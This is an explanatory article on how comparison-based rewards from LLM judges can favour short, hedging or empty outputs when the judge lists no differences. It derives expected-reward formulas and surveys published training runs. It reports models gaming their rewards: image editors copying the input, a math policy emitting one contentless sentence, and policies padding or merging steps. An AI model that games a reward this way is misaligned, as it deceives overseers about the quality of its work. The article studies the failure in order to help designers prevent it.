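# Rewarding samples in which a judge finds no differences: why the maximum reward favours short or non-committal outputs, and what to assign instead

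## How a judge's comparison becomes a reward, and when it has no answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes a simple program can do the scoring, for example by checking the final answer to a sum. Many tasks people give language models can't be checked this way, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge. Some judges pick the better of two answers. Others produce a list, such as the differences between the two answers, and a few lines of code convert the list into a number, the reward.

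The judge's list of differences can be empty. The reward is then either undefined or the highest possible, depending on the code, and in the second case training can push the model towards answers that give a judge nothing to find. There is no established term for a training sample with an empty list, but "zero-difference sample" describes it.

### Policy, judge and advantage

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from older work on games and robots, where it means a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how these terms apply to language models. The situation is a prompt, the action is the model's entire reply, and the episode ends after that reply. The reward is usually a scalar, a single number for the whole reply. Even if a judge writes a detailed critique, the policy learns from it only through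 that number.

A judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with instructions, a question and two replies. Lambert reprints a well-known example of such a prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the replies' length and order, and to finish with one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. One of these labels always applies, but a judge asked to list the differences between two replies may find none.

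To turn rewards into updates, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. The policy replies to the same prompt several times, each reply gets a reward, and the algorithm computes for each reply an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reply's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the reply more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero does not change the policy. Suppose four replies receive rewards of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these advantages.

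Under GRPO, whether a reward of 0.8 encourages or discourages a reply depends on the rewards for the other replies to the same prompt. The same is true of any reward a designer picks for an empty list. Lambert points out that dividing by s, the spread of the group's rewards, enlarges the updates on prompts where the rewards barely vary, which is why a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, r − m and s are both zero, so GRPO's advantage, (r − m)/s, is also zero over zero. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero and leaves the policy unchanged. This is sensible, since the rewards give no reason to prefer one reply to another.

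### Two swimmers

Suppose a developer wants to train a model (the policy) to treat people of different ages fairly. The policy gets two prompts asking how to start learning to swim, identical except that the person is 30 in one and 70 in the other. It answers both, and the pair of answers counts as one sample. A judge reads the answers side by side, lists the differences in treatment and marks each one acceptable or unacceptable. If the judge lists *n* differences and marks *a* of them acceptable, the reward for the pair is *a*/*n*.

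Say the judge finds four differences. Only the 70-year-old is advised to see a doctor first about any heart trouble, and only the 70-year-old gets a gentler schedule for the early weeks. The judge accepts both differences as reasonable. But only the 30-year-old is told how to breathe during front crawl, and only the 70-year-old gets a paragraph of congratulations on being so brave. The judge rejects both. With a = 2 and n = 4, the reward is 0.5. GRPO would sample several such pairs from the policy for the same two prompts and compare their rewards.

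A comparison reward is one that code computes from the items a judge lists when comparing an output with something else, which need not be a second answer. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a metric in a toolkit for testing AI applications, compares an answer with the documents that the application retrieved. A judge extracts the claims in the answer and decides which are truthful, and the score is the number of truthful claims divided by the total number of claims. DeepEval offers this as a test score, but a developer could also train on it. The documentation includes a sample prompt for extracting claims, in which the correct output for a sentence about what CNN says about the sun is an empty list, but the documentation doesn't specify a score for an answer that yields no claims.

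A designer could also start from a full mark and subtract. One penalty reward of this kind is 1 minus 0.1 for every unacceptable difference, which gives the swimmers' pair 0.8. The two rewards disagree about a good deal besides the empty case:

| The judge's list | Ratio, a/n | Penalty, 1 − 0.1 per unacceptable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Four differences, two acceptable | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Four differences, all acceptable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
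| One difference, unacceptable | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| No differences | undefined | 1.00 |

### An undefined reward and an unearned one

In the last row the ratio is zero over zero. Plain Python stops with an error. The numerical libraries used in training tend to return "not a number" instead, and this value spreads through the group's mean and standard deviation into every advantage in the group. Either way, the designer is likely to notice soon and write a special case.

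The penalty reward involves no division, so it gives no such warning, and searching the code for divisions by zero will not reveal the problem. When the judge finds no differences, as in the last row of the table, the reward is 1.00 and the training run continues. The second row has the same reward, but it is based on four differences that the judge examined and found acceptable.

An output can get full marks for having no faults even when the judge has a list of claims to check. In *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a developer, eyanpen, describes a system that gave a long technical answer about 5G networks after retrieving little more than tables of contents. The judge extracted 20 claims and returned "idk" for every one, since the retrieved text had no bearing on them. By default, DeepEval takes marks off only for contradictions, so the answer scored 1.00. With an optional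 setting that treats undecided claims as failures, the same verdicts give a score of 0. This is one developer's anecdote, but the arithmetic is easy to check, and *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* makes the wider point that scores of this type favour an output that says almost nothing.

Someone might deliberately give an empty list of differences the maximum reward because it seems logical. A statement about every member of a group is vacuously true when the group has no members, so "all the differences are acceptable" is true when there are no differences. Python's built-in `all()` function likewise returns `True` for an empty list, and a programmer who needs a value for n = 0 can feel justified in writing 1.

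Programmers have argued over whether this is misleading. Chase (2009), in *any(), all() and empty iterable*, a message on a Python mailing list, objected that an empty list has no item that is true or false. Paul Rubin replied that "all the items are true" means the same as "no item is false", and an empty list has no false items. Rubin is right about the logic, but Chase's objection is closer to the problem with rewards. A reward of 1 trains the model as if the output were good, while the logic supports only the weaker claim that the judge recorded nothing bad.

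The same logic could justify a reward of 0 instead of 1, because "All the differences are unacceptable" is also true of an empty list. Precision, the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct, is also zero over zero when the classifier makes no positive predictions. For this case, the function documented in *sklearn.metrics.precision score*, part of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, lets the programmer choose 0, 1 or "not a number", which is excluded from any average. By default, the function returns 0 and prints a warning.

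Adding GRPO's small constant to the denominator of a/n doesn't settle what the reward for an empty list should be either, because it just makes that reward zero. A zero advantage leaves the policy unchanged, but zero is the lowest possible ratio reward. The reward for the empty case, c, is therefore a choice, even for someone who only copies a default. With c = 1, a policy can raise its reward by giving the judge less to read.

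### RightDiff, a judge that lists differences

RightDiff, built by Chen and colleagues, is a modern example of a judge that lists differences. It is a reward model, a model that judges the outputs of other models, and it takes a question and two responses. In a single run of text, it lists the differences between the responses, turns the important ones into a short rubric, compares the responses on each rubric item, and then picks a winner.

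For each difference it lists, the judge must quote a short passage from each response, name the requirement in the question that the difference bears on, and label the difference material or immaterial. A difference is material if it changes how useful the answer is, for example by altering a conclusion or dropping required content. Differences in style, length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the question asks for them or the content is otherwise identical. The judge may list at most six differences, and in the authors' tests the finished version listed an average of 3.3 per pair.

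The judge may declare a tie on single rubric items but not in the final verdict, where the prompt reads "Do not declare a tie." If the outputs tie on every hard rule, the judge must decide on softer principles, and if they tie on those too, on whatever lesser consideration remains.

RightDiff does not have the fault described above. It outputs a choice between A and B and never divides one count of differences by another, so a short list of differences does not raise the responses' reward. The reward that trains the judge also avoids this fault. It is zero unless the judge picks the right winner. If the judge does, the reward depends on how well its differences and rubric items match a reference list. The denominator is the length of that reference list, which the judge cannot shrink by writing less. A judge that wrote no differences and no rubric would match nothing and score 0.

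A forced choice makes one response the winner and the other the loser even when they are equally good. *MatrixReward* (2026), which also uses a judge to compare responses on one dimension at a time, allows a tie on a dimension and gives each response half a point. The swimmers' reward, a/n, cannot represent a tie because it counts only the differences.

### What an empty list can mean

Suppose the judge returns no differences for the two swimmers. The policy may have treated them equally well, giving each a full plan with the breathing drills, the gentle schedule and the advice about heart trouble. This is real agreement, which a designer might well want to reward.

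Both answers may instead say only that it depends on the person and that a local instructor can advise. The judge is again correct to list no differences, but this time because the answers offer almost no comparison axes, meaning points on which both say or do something that a reader could compare. Two blank replies would be the extreme case. The list is as empty as it was for the two full plans, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the answers themselves.

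The remaining possibility is that the judge missed differences that exist. The length of a judge's list depends on the judge as well as on the answers. When Chen and colleagues trained versions of the same judge under different rewards, the average number of differences listed per pair ranged from 2.5, when only the final verdict counted, to 8.1, when nothing stopped the judge from padding. A judge that tends to write short lists will sometimes list no differences when there are some.

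A malformed reply from the judge can have the same effect. If the code that reads the reply falls back on an empty list, the failed request looks exactly like perfect agreement. *MatrixReward* accepts a tie as a valid verdict but retries after an invalid reply, making up to three attempts. If a required request still fails, every sample in the group receives the same reward. Under the GRPO formula, every advantage in that group is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the failed comparison.

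## Work out what the maximum default teaches the model

Suppose the designer of the swimmers' reward sets c = 1 for the empty case, so that a pair of answers gets the maximum reward whenever the judge lists no differences. To see what this teaches the policy, we can hold the fairness of the treatment fixed and calculate the average reward for answers of different lengths. If shorter answers earn more, the policy can increase its reward by shortening its answers, without treating the two swimmers any more fairly.

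### The expected reward

Suppose a judge compares two answers on m axes, such as breathing drills, the schedule for the first weeks and advice about seeing a doctor. (This m is not the mean in GRPO's formula.) On each axis the judge finds a difference with probability p, and it accepts each difference with probability q. Assume for now that these events are independent and that p and q do not depend on the length of the answers.

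If the judge finds at least one difference, the average reward is q, regardless of how many it finds. A single difference earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of q. With four differences, the expected number of acceptable ones is 4q, and dividing by four gives q again.

The list is empty only if none of the m axes produces a difference. The probability of this is

P0 = (1 − p)^m

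and the reward is then c. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

expected reward = (1 − P0)·q + P0·c = q + (c − q)·P0

Length enters this formula only through P0, which rises as m falls. If c is greater than q, a higher P0 means a higher reward, so shorter answers get higher rewards. When c = 1, c is greater than q unless the judge accepts every difference it finds.

The table uses p = 0.2 and q = 0.6. Its last column is for the penalty reward, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each unacceptable difference.

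| Comparison axes, m | Chance of an empty list, P0 | Ratio reward with c = 1 | Penalty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio reward is about 0.64 for answers with ten comparable points, 0.86 for answers with two, and 1 for answers with none. In every row the judge would reject 40% of the differences it found, so the treatment of the two swimmers has not improved.

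Fairer treatment also raises the reward. If the policy keeps all ten points and halves the share of unacceptable differences, so that q goes from 0.6 to 0.8, its reward rises from 0.64 to 0.82. But cutting the answers to two points and changing nothing else raises the reward more, and is probably easier to learn. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about rewards for factual precision. A model can produce one correct fact far more easily than 50 facts without an error, and both answers get a perfect score.

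The incentive to drop an axis is weak for long answers and grows as they get shorter. Dropping one adds about 0.01 to the expected ratio reward when there are ten axes, and 0.08 when only one is left.

### The penalty reward and the size of the update

Each axis produces an unacceptable difference with probability p·(1 − q), and each of these costs 0.1, so the penalty reward has the expected value

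1 − 0.1·m·p·(1 − q)

This formula has no c because an empty list leaves nothing to subtract and so gets the full mark. With the same numbers as before, each extra axis lowers the reward by 0.008. GRPO magnifies this small difference when it divides by the spread of the rewards.

Suppose the policy samples four pairs of answers. The judge lists two differences in the first pair and accepts one, lists four in the second and accepts two, lists five in the third and accepts three, and finds none in the fourth. The ratio rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 and 1.00, which give the fourth pair an advantage of +1.70. The penalty rewards are 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 1.00, which give it an advantage of +1.51. The gap between the best and worst reward is 0.5 with the ratio and only 0.2 with the penalty, yet the penalty pushes the policy towards the fourth pair nearly as strongly. Dr. GRPO would preserve more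 of the contrast, giving the fourth pair advantages of 0.35 with the ratio and 0.125 with the penalty.

Neither reward can exceed 1, so a pair with an empty list can never score below its group's mean. Training either makes such a pair more likely or leaves it alone. How fast the policy moves in that direction depends on how often it already produces such pairs and on the rest of the training set-up, which often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

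### Hedging lowers p instead of m

An answer can raise ten topics and still give the judge very little to compare. It might mention breathing, schedules and doctors, but say each time that it depends on the person and an instructor can advise. There are still ten axes, but the chance p of a difference on each one drops. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the judge returns an empty list 60% of the time and the expected ratio reward is 0.84, close to the 0.86 for an answer that states two points plainly.

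The chance of getting the maximum reward depends roughly on m·p, the number of differences the judge can expect to find, which is 0.5 for the ten vague points and 0.4 for the two plain ones. A minimum length would therefore stop the policy from saying less, but not from being vague. The two habits can also appear together, as in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), where a policy trained without a minimum length settled on short, hedging replies.

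Treating people equally also lowers p. If the policy gives both swimmers the same full plan, the judge finds few differences and the reward rises by the same formula. So the reward encourages the behaviour the designer wants, but it encourages evasion just as much, and evasion may be easier to learn.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, measured a similar trade-off in political answers. They gave models matched requests about left-coded and right-coded subjects, such as explaining what is bad about socialism and what is bad about capitalism. One judge read each pair of answers together and scored how evenly the model's rhetoric treated the two subjects, and another scored each answer separately for helpfulness. When they put Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness before every request to Claude Opus 4.7, its balance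 score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. This involved no training, so it doesn't show that a reward would produce the same behaviour, but it does show that a model can look more balanced while becoming less useful.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The penalty formula holds whether or not the differences are independent, because expected penalties add up either way. The ratio formula needs independence only for calculating P0. If differences come in clumps, the probability of an empty list is higher than (1 − p)^m.

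In the extreme case, the two answers differ on every axis or on none. With p = 0.2, the judge then returns an empty list 80% of the time whether there are ten axes or one, so the expected reward is 0.92 in both cases. Trimming an answer from ten points to two would not raise the expected reward, but removing the last remaining point still would, and so would hedging.

The closest evidence on whether differences between answers clump together comes from a study of factual errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) split biographies written by GPT-4o into single facts and checked each one. The correlation between errors in adjacent facts was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for facts further apart. When they replaced the opening sentence with a false version, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% of facts supported,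 against 90.8%). If differences behave like errors, treating them as independent is a tolerable approximation.

The assumption that q stays constant is less secure. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 100-word biographies, the evidence supported 94.5% of the facts, compared with 90.5% for 500-word biographies. They attribute the drop to the model running out of facts it has learned well and moving on to ones it has learned less well. If acceptability follows the same pattern, q falls as m rises, and short answers receive higher rewards even when the judge's list is not empty. Changing c would not remove that part of the incentive.

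A fall in m can also be an improvement if the policy drops its worst points first. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), models trained with a reward that favours saying less made substantially fewer false claims in long answers, but nearly as many correct ones.

The value of q could instead rise with length. A longer answer might explain why the 70-year-old should see a doctor first, which might persuade the judge to accept the difference. But the effect would have to be large. For ten points to earn as much as two points with q = 0.6, the judge would have to accept 84% of the differences. To match a pair of blank answers, it would have to accept all of them.

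### Which designs are exposed

A policy can exploit a comparison reward that defaults to the maximum if it writes both sides of the comparison, or if the judge's list of differences does not include omissions.

The swimmers' reward is vulnerable because the policy writes both answers and can remove content from both. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a related design, in which the policy answers several paraphrases of one question and each answer is rewarded for resembling the others. A term for accuracy is optional. This reward measures word overlap and doesn't use a list of differences, but a policy could still score well by giving the same bland sentence every time. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) pairs its consistency reward with one for helpfulness,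 partly to avoid uniformly short responses. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which models rewarded for agreeing with themselves collapsed into trivial consensus.

The same problem arose before language models in peer prediction, a branch of economics and computer science. There, a designer can't check people's reports, so pays them according to how their reports compare with each other. Two restaurant reviewers who earn money for agreeing can both write "good" without eating anything. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls such uninformative equilibria a long-standing concern, and constructs a payment rule under which honest reporting pays strictly more than reporting without examining the item.

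Comparing answers with a fixed text still favours short or blank answers if only contradictions count. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a reward of 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A blank answer earns 1 however many relevant facts the documents contain, because it contradicts none of them. If each claim has an 8% chance of contradicting the documents, an answer with ten claims earns 0.43 on average and an answer with two earns 0.85.

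The argument fails when the other side is a detailed reference that the policy cannot change and the judge lists omissions as faults, because a short answer then produces a long list. Suppose one of the swimmers' answers is a reference plan with ten points, and the judge lists every point missing from the policy's answer as an unacceptable difference. With p and q as before, covering all ten points still earns 0.64 under the ratio reward, while leaving out one point earns 0.33, covering only two earns 0.03, and a blank answer earns 0. The penalty reward falls in the same order, from 0.92 to 0.83, 0.18 and 0.

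*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images with a reward of this kind. A judge compares the policy's caption with a detailed reference caption, checks each difference against the image and records the errors on each side, including omitted details. One version of the reward is 1 minus the share of differences on which the policy's caption is wrong, with more weight on serious errors. Although the judge records omissions, *ClaimDiff-RL* does not give full marks for an empty list, because empty lists "can make short or non-committal captions appear artificially good".

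Their caution makes sense because a judge can miss omissions. If the judge lists an omitted point with probability d, then under the penalty reward, leaving out a point lowers the reward by 0.1·d on average, and including it lowers the reward by 0.1·p·(1 − q). Omission therefore earns a higher reward on average whenever d is below p·(1 − q), which is 0.08 in the example. With a judge that caught one omission in ten, including the point would earn more.

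Some judges may not manage even that. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of medical consultation notes, each with a single error. They gave judges the transcript and tested whether the flawed note scored below the intact one. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. When judging single notes, none of the eight reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than intact ones, so d was close to zero in practice.

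Asking the judge a different question helped. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript, then check each one against the note. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the perfect ones. A single prompt that combined the two steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods would meet the 0.08 threshold if these rates held for comparisons between answers, but they may not.

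A reference also helps the judge find missing facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* tested the same judge on captions of 160 images, with and without a human-written reference caption. The judge found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption with the reference and 0.44 without it.

Counting omissions can instead make the policy write too much. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on the share of a fixed list of desired points that each answer covered. Its answers became longer and less accurate, and on medical questions a judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also depended on whether each sentence was necessary and correct, the figure was 68.0%.

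## Recognise the failure in trained models

The formulas show which behaviour a reward favours, but not whether a real policy learns that behaviour. Several research groups have published training runs in which a policy did. In some runs, there were no differences for the judge to find. In others, there was no second text or picture to compare, and the policy avoided faults by leaving out content. Most of the runs involved image editing or mathematics, where it is easy to see that a picture is unchanged or that a solution stops after one sentence. It would be harder to notice a chatbot gradually dropping points from its swimming advice.

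### Editors that return the original picture

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction, such as adding a hat to a statue. A good editor adds the hat and leaves the rest alone. A reward for leaving the rest alone is a comparison reward, and if the editor returns the picture unchanged, the judge's list of differences is empty.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with a judge that gives each edited picture two scores from 1 to 5. Execution is how well the picture follows the instruction, and consistency is how well it preserves everything the instruction did not mention. To make the judge's training data, the researchers had one model describe every difference between the original and the edited picture, then had a model score the edit using that description. They did this because models were better at spotting differences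 than at grading an edit directly.

The first version of the reward rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them:

reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

The policy trained on this reward learned to return pictures nearly identical to the input. If an unchanged picture scores 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, its reward is the average, 0.5. A clumsy edit rated 2 out of 5 for execution and 3 out of 5 for consistency has rescaled scores of 0.25 and 0.5, so it earns 0.375, less than the unchanged picture.

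A good edit would have earned more, up to 1. The researchers say the model learned the shortcut because consistency is much easier to raise than execution. A model can evidently learn a shortcut even if it earns only half the maximum reward, and in the swimmers' reward with c = 1 the shortcut earns the full maximum.

Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 cut the reward for an unchanged picture to 0.4. This helped, but the policy still edited worse than before training. The researchers then multiplied the scores instead of adding them, and called the result consistency-modulated execution:

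reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An unchanged picture now earns 0, because perfect consistency multiplied by no execution is nothing. The clumsy edit earns 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so a poor attempt beats no attempt. The researchers compared the three formulas on two public benchmarks, GEdit-Bench and ImgEdit. The rewards for an unchanged picture in this table follow from the formulas, and the other columns are the published results:

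| Training reward | Reward for an unchanged picture | Following instructions (GEdit) | Picture quality (GEdit) | Overall (GEdit) | Overall (ImgEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | – | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 execution, 0.4 consistency | 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Consistency-modulated execution | 0 | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

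With equal weights, the score for following instructions collapsed while the score for picture quality reached the highest value in the table. The copies looked fine because the input pictures did. A developer who tracked only quality and consistency would have thought the training was going well.

All three runs used the same judge, so the last run's improvement did not come from a more accurate judge. Changing the formula raised the overall GEdit score from 1.06 to 7.84. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their judge with either of two general-purpose models, the score was 7.69 or 7.65.

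A text-to-image model trained with a reward only for following the prompt showed a related problem. It behaved as intended on long, detailed prompts, but when a short prompt just named an object, it drew a black shadow of the object, which technically satisfied the prompt. Short prompts give the judge little to check, and an average over all prompts could hide the problem, so it is worth checking the prompts with the fewest requirements separately.

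### A copying failure that most measures missed

In *ProductConsistency*, Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026) set out to train an image editor to place a product in a new advertising scene without changing its shape or garbling its label. They first trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on examples of good edits, then compared several rewards for reinforcement learning. One reward measured how similar the product cut out of the edited picture was to the product cut out of the original. Because this reward ignored the background, placing the unaltered product in a new scene would have earned the maximum reward. The policy learned to reproduce the whole input picture instead.

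The researchers measured the results with software and with GPT-5.1 as a judge. The table compares the copying model with the original editor and with a model trained on the caption-based reward they eventually chose. Higher is better for every measure except label errors.

| Measure | Original editor | Cut-out similarity reward | Caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | 1.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
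| Product similarity (CLIP) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Product similarity (DINO) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Product consistency, GPT-5.1 | 8.46 | 9.09 | 8.89 |
| Text fidelity, GPT-5.1 | 7.60 | 9.21 | 8.89 |
| Aesthetics and instruction following, GPT-5.1 | 8.25 | 5.39 | 8.34 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.1 scores | 8.10 | 7.90 | 8.71 |

The copying model came first on five of the six separate measures, though only narrowly on label errors. All five measure whether the product stays the same, as it does in a copy. Only the score that covered aesthetics and instruction following showed the failure. Even the average of the GPT-5.1 scores was just 0.2 lower than the original editor's, a drop that a developer could easily have dismissed as a trade-off for better labels. Khanna and colleagues judged the model unusable for advertising.

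For the caption reward, a vision-language model describes the product in the edited picture, and the reward is the similarity between this caption and the description from which the researchers generated the product. An unchanged picture should also score well, because its caption would closely match the description. Yet the policy trained with this reward did not learn to leave pictures unchanged, probably because a competent edit produces almost the same caption and so scores nearly as well. If so, whether a policy learns to copy depends on how much more reward a copy gets than a competent edit, as well as on whether copies score well at all.

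### Pictures with nothing to match

An unchanged picture still has plenty of content for a judge to compare. In a study of three-dimensional scenes, the policy removed the content. This is the most literal published case of an output lacking the features a judge would compare.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Edit in 2D, Verify in 3D*, trained an image editor, FLUX-Kontext, to edit nine views of a scene at once. If the instruction is to give a man glasses, the glasses must have the same shape and position from every angle. The researchers tested several rewards for this kind of agreement. One used structure-from-motion, a long-established technique that finds distinctive points in each picture, such as the corner of an eye, and matches them across views. It works out where each point lies in space, then checks how far that position is from where the point appears in each picture. The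 reward was

r = (N / M) × exp(−e)

where M is the number of views, N is the number that the technique managed to fit into the scene, and e is the average error over all the matched points. If the views disagree, e rises and the reward falls.

The policy quickly learned to produce flat pictures without texture. These had few distinctive points, so there was little to match and very little error. In effect, each matched point is a comparison axis, and the policy had removed most of them. The two swimmers' answers also lack axes to compare when both say only that it depends on the person. The average error doesn't reflect the missing axes, because it leaves out any point that the technique fails to match. If no points matched, e would be zero divided by zero.

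The factor N/M offers some protection against completely blank views, since the technique should be unable to fit them into the scene. But it counts every placed view in full, whether the view rests on a handful of points or on thousands, so it doesn't measure how much there is to compare. A swimmers' reward that checked only that neither answer was blank would have the same gap.

Wang and colleagues noticed the failure in the pictures and in two scores outside this reward. GPT-4.1 gave the results an average of 0.97 for quality and following the instruction, compared with 5.26 for the researchers' preferred reward. A separate measure of disagreement between views was 0.201, the worst of any version they tested, compared with 0.077 for the preferred reward. The policy had therefore gained reward for consistency while its pictures became less consistent. These were small runs on face scenes,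 with a little over 200 training samples.

When the researchers used that separate measure as the reward, the policy made blurry pictures. Blurring removes the fine detail on which two views could disagree, so the measured disagreement fell to 0.065, the lowest of all, but GPT-4.1 rated the pictures only 1.41. The measure had exposed the textureless pictures, but the blurry ones scored best on it because the policy was now training on it.

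Their preferred judge was VGGT, a neural network that reconstructs scenes from pictures. Its confidence drops when views contradict each other, and training on large amounts of real-world data made it less prone to errors on blank surfaces. VGGT weakened the drift towards less detail but did not stop it. They also added a reward for keeping one of the nine views close to a good edit made in advance. Without this reward, the pictures became too smooth and the rating dropped from 5.26 to 4.34.

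### Identical answers and empty ones

In mathematics, a policy can remove the differences between its answers without leaving them blank. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to each problem and used the solutions' consensus in place of the true answer. No judge listed differences, but the policy wrote all the solutions being compared, as in the swimmers' example. At first, this worked about as well as training on the true answers, so a trial run of 100 steps would have shown nothing wrong. After 150 steps, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers for the maximum reward.

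Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw a policy discard nearly everything. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on competition problems using GRPO. The judge was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was built to find the first wrong step, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. The policy collapsed to one response, whatever the problem:

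"Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the judge has nothing to mark wrong.

Taking the lowest score encourages this because, if the scores of the existing steps stay the same, another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The penalty reward for the swimmers works the same way, except that the judge has two answers to compare. In the mathematics run the judge had only one answer, so the empty list was a list of errors, not differences.

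In one test before training, the researchers removed the question and showed the judge only the solution. The judge's score fell by just 0.07 on average, which suggests that it barely used the question and so was unlikely to penalise a response for not answering it.

The researchers also searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The search worked very well against a different judge, but the rewards from the Qwen judge went down. The Qwen result was falsely reassuring, because a search that only adds text cannot find an exploit that consists of leaving text out.

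Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the judge that had proved easier to fool, estimates how likely a solution is to succeed. The researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. With the same policy and problems, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. The policy wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning instead of an empty sentence. The two judges differ in size, training and what they measure, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the change. It does suggest that a reward for apparent progress can prevent empty answers without producing correct ones.

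Tiwari and colleagues could spot both failures by plotting reward alongside accuracy, because competition problems have known answers. The question of how a 70-year-old should start swimming has no known answer to check against, so a developer would need another way to measure the quality of the advice.

In a training run reported in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), 200 of the 216 wrong answers that the judge accepted were blank, even though the judge had reference answers to check them against.

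### Fewer steps, or more of them

A judge's list can also shrink while the content stays the same. In other runs, Rahman and colleagues had the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, put each step of its solution between tags, and had a judge mark each step right or wrong. One reward formula they tested, taken from earlier work, gives each of a solution's K steps +1/K if correct and −1/K if not. It then subtracts the average over all steps in the group from each step's value and adds up the results.

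The values for a fully correct solution add up to 1, whether it has one step or ten. But the formula subtracts the average, μ, once for every step, so the total for K steps is proportional to 1 − Kμ. If μ is 0.08, that expression is 0.20 for a correct ten-step solution and 0.92 for a correct one-step solution. Although the rest of the training signal came from the judge's verdict on the whole solution, this total, which made up only a fifth of the signal, was enough to make the policy put entire solutions in a single pair of tags.

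An answer that is no longer divided into steps could still contain all the working, so the number of items a judge examines is an unreliable measure of how much an answer contains. Similarly, a policy could merge ten pieces of swimming advice into one paragraph, and a judge might then list one broad difference instead of several specific ones.

Another formula had the opposite effect. It weighted the share of correct steps at 0.4 and the verdict on the whole solution at 0.6. The policy learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps, since each easy step raised the share. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. This formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four ways of using the judge that the researchers compared.

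The ratio reward for the swimmers, a/n, has the same weakness. If the policy adds six harmless differences to the original four, such as recommending a blue towel to one swimmer and a green one to the other, and the judge accepts them all, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the unequal advice about breathing remains. With c = 1, a policy can raise its reward by saying almost nothing or by adding trivia, and a designer who watches only for short answers will miss the trivia. The penalty reward gives no credit for acceptable differences, so padding doesn't raise it.

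In both step-counting runs, the reward curve alone looked like progress. The researchers found the cause of the failure by plotting the average number of steps next to the reward.

### When shorter answers are not a sign of gaming

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to explain their own decisions more honestly, and the explanations became shorter. In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer that Jordan wanted to help, but if the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late", it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and leave it out otherwise.

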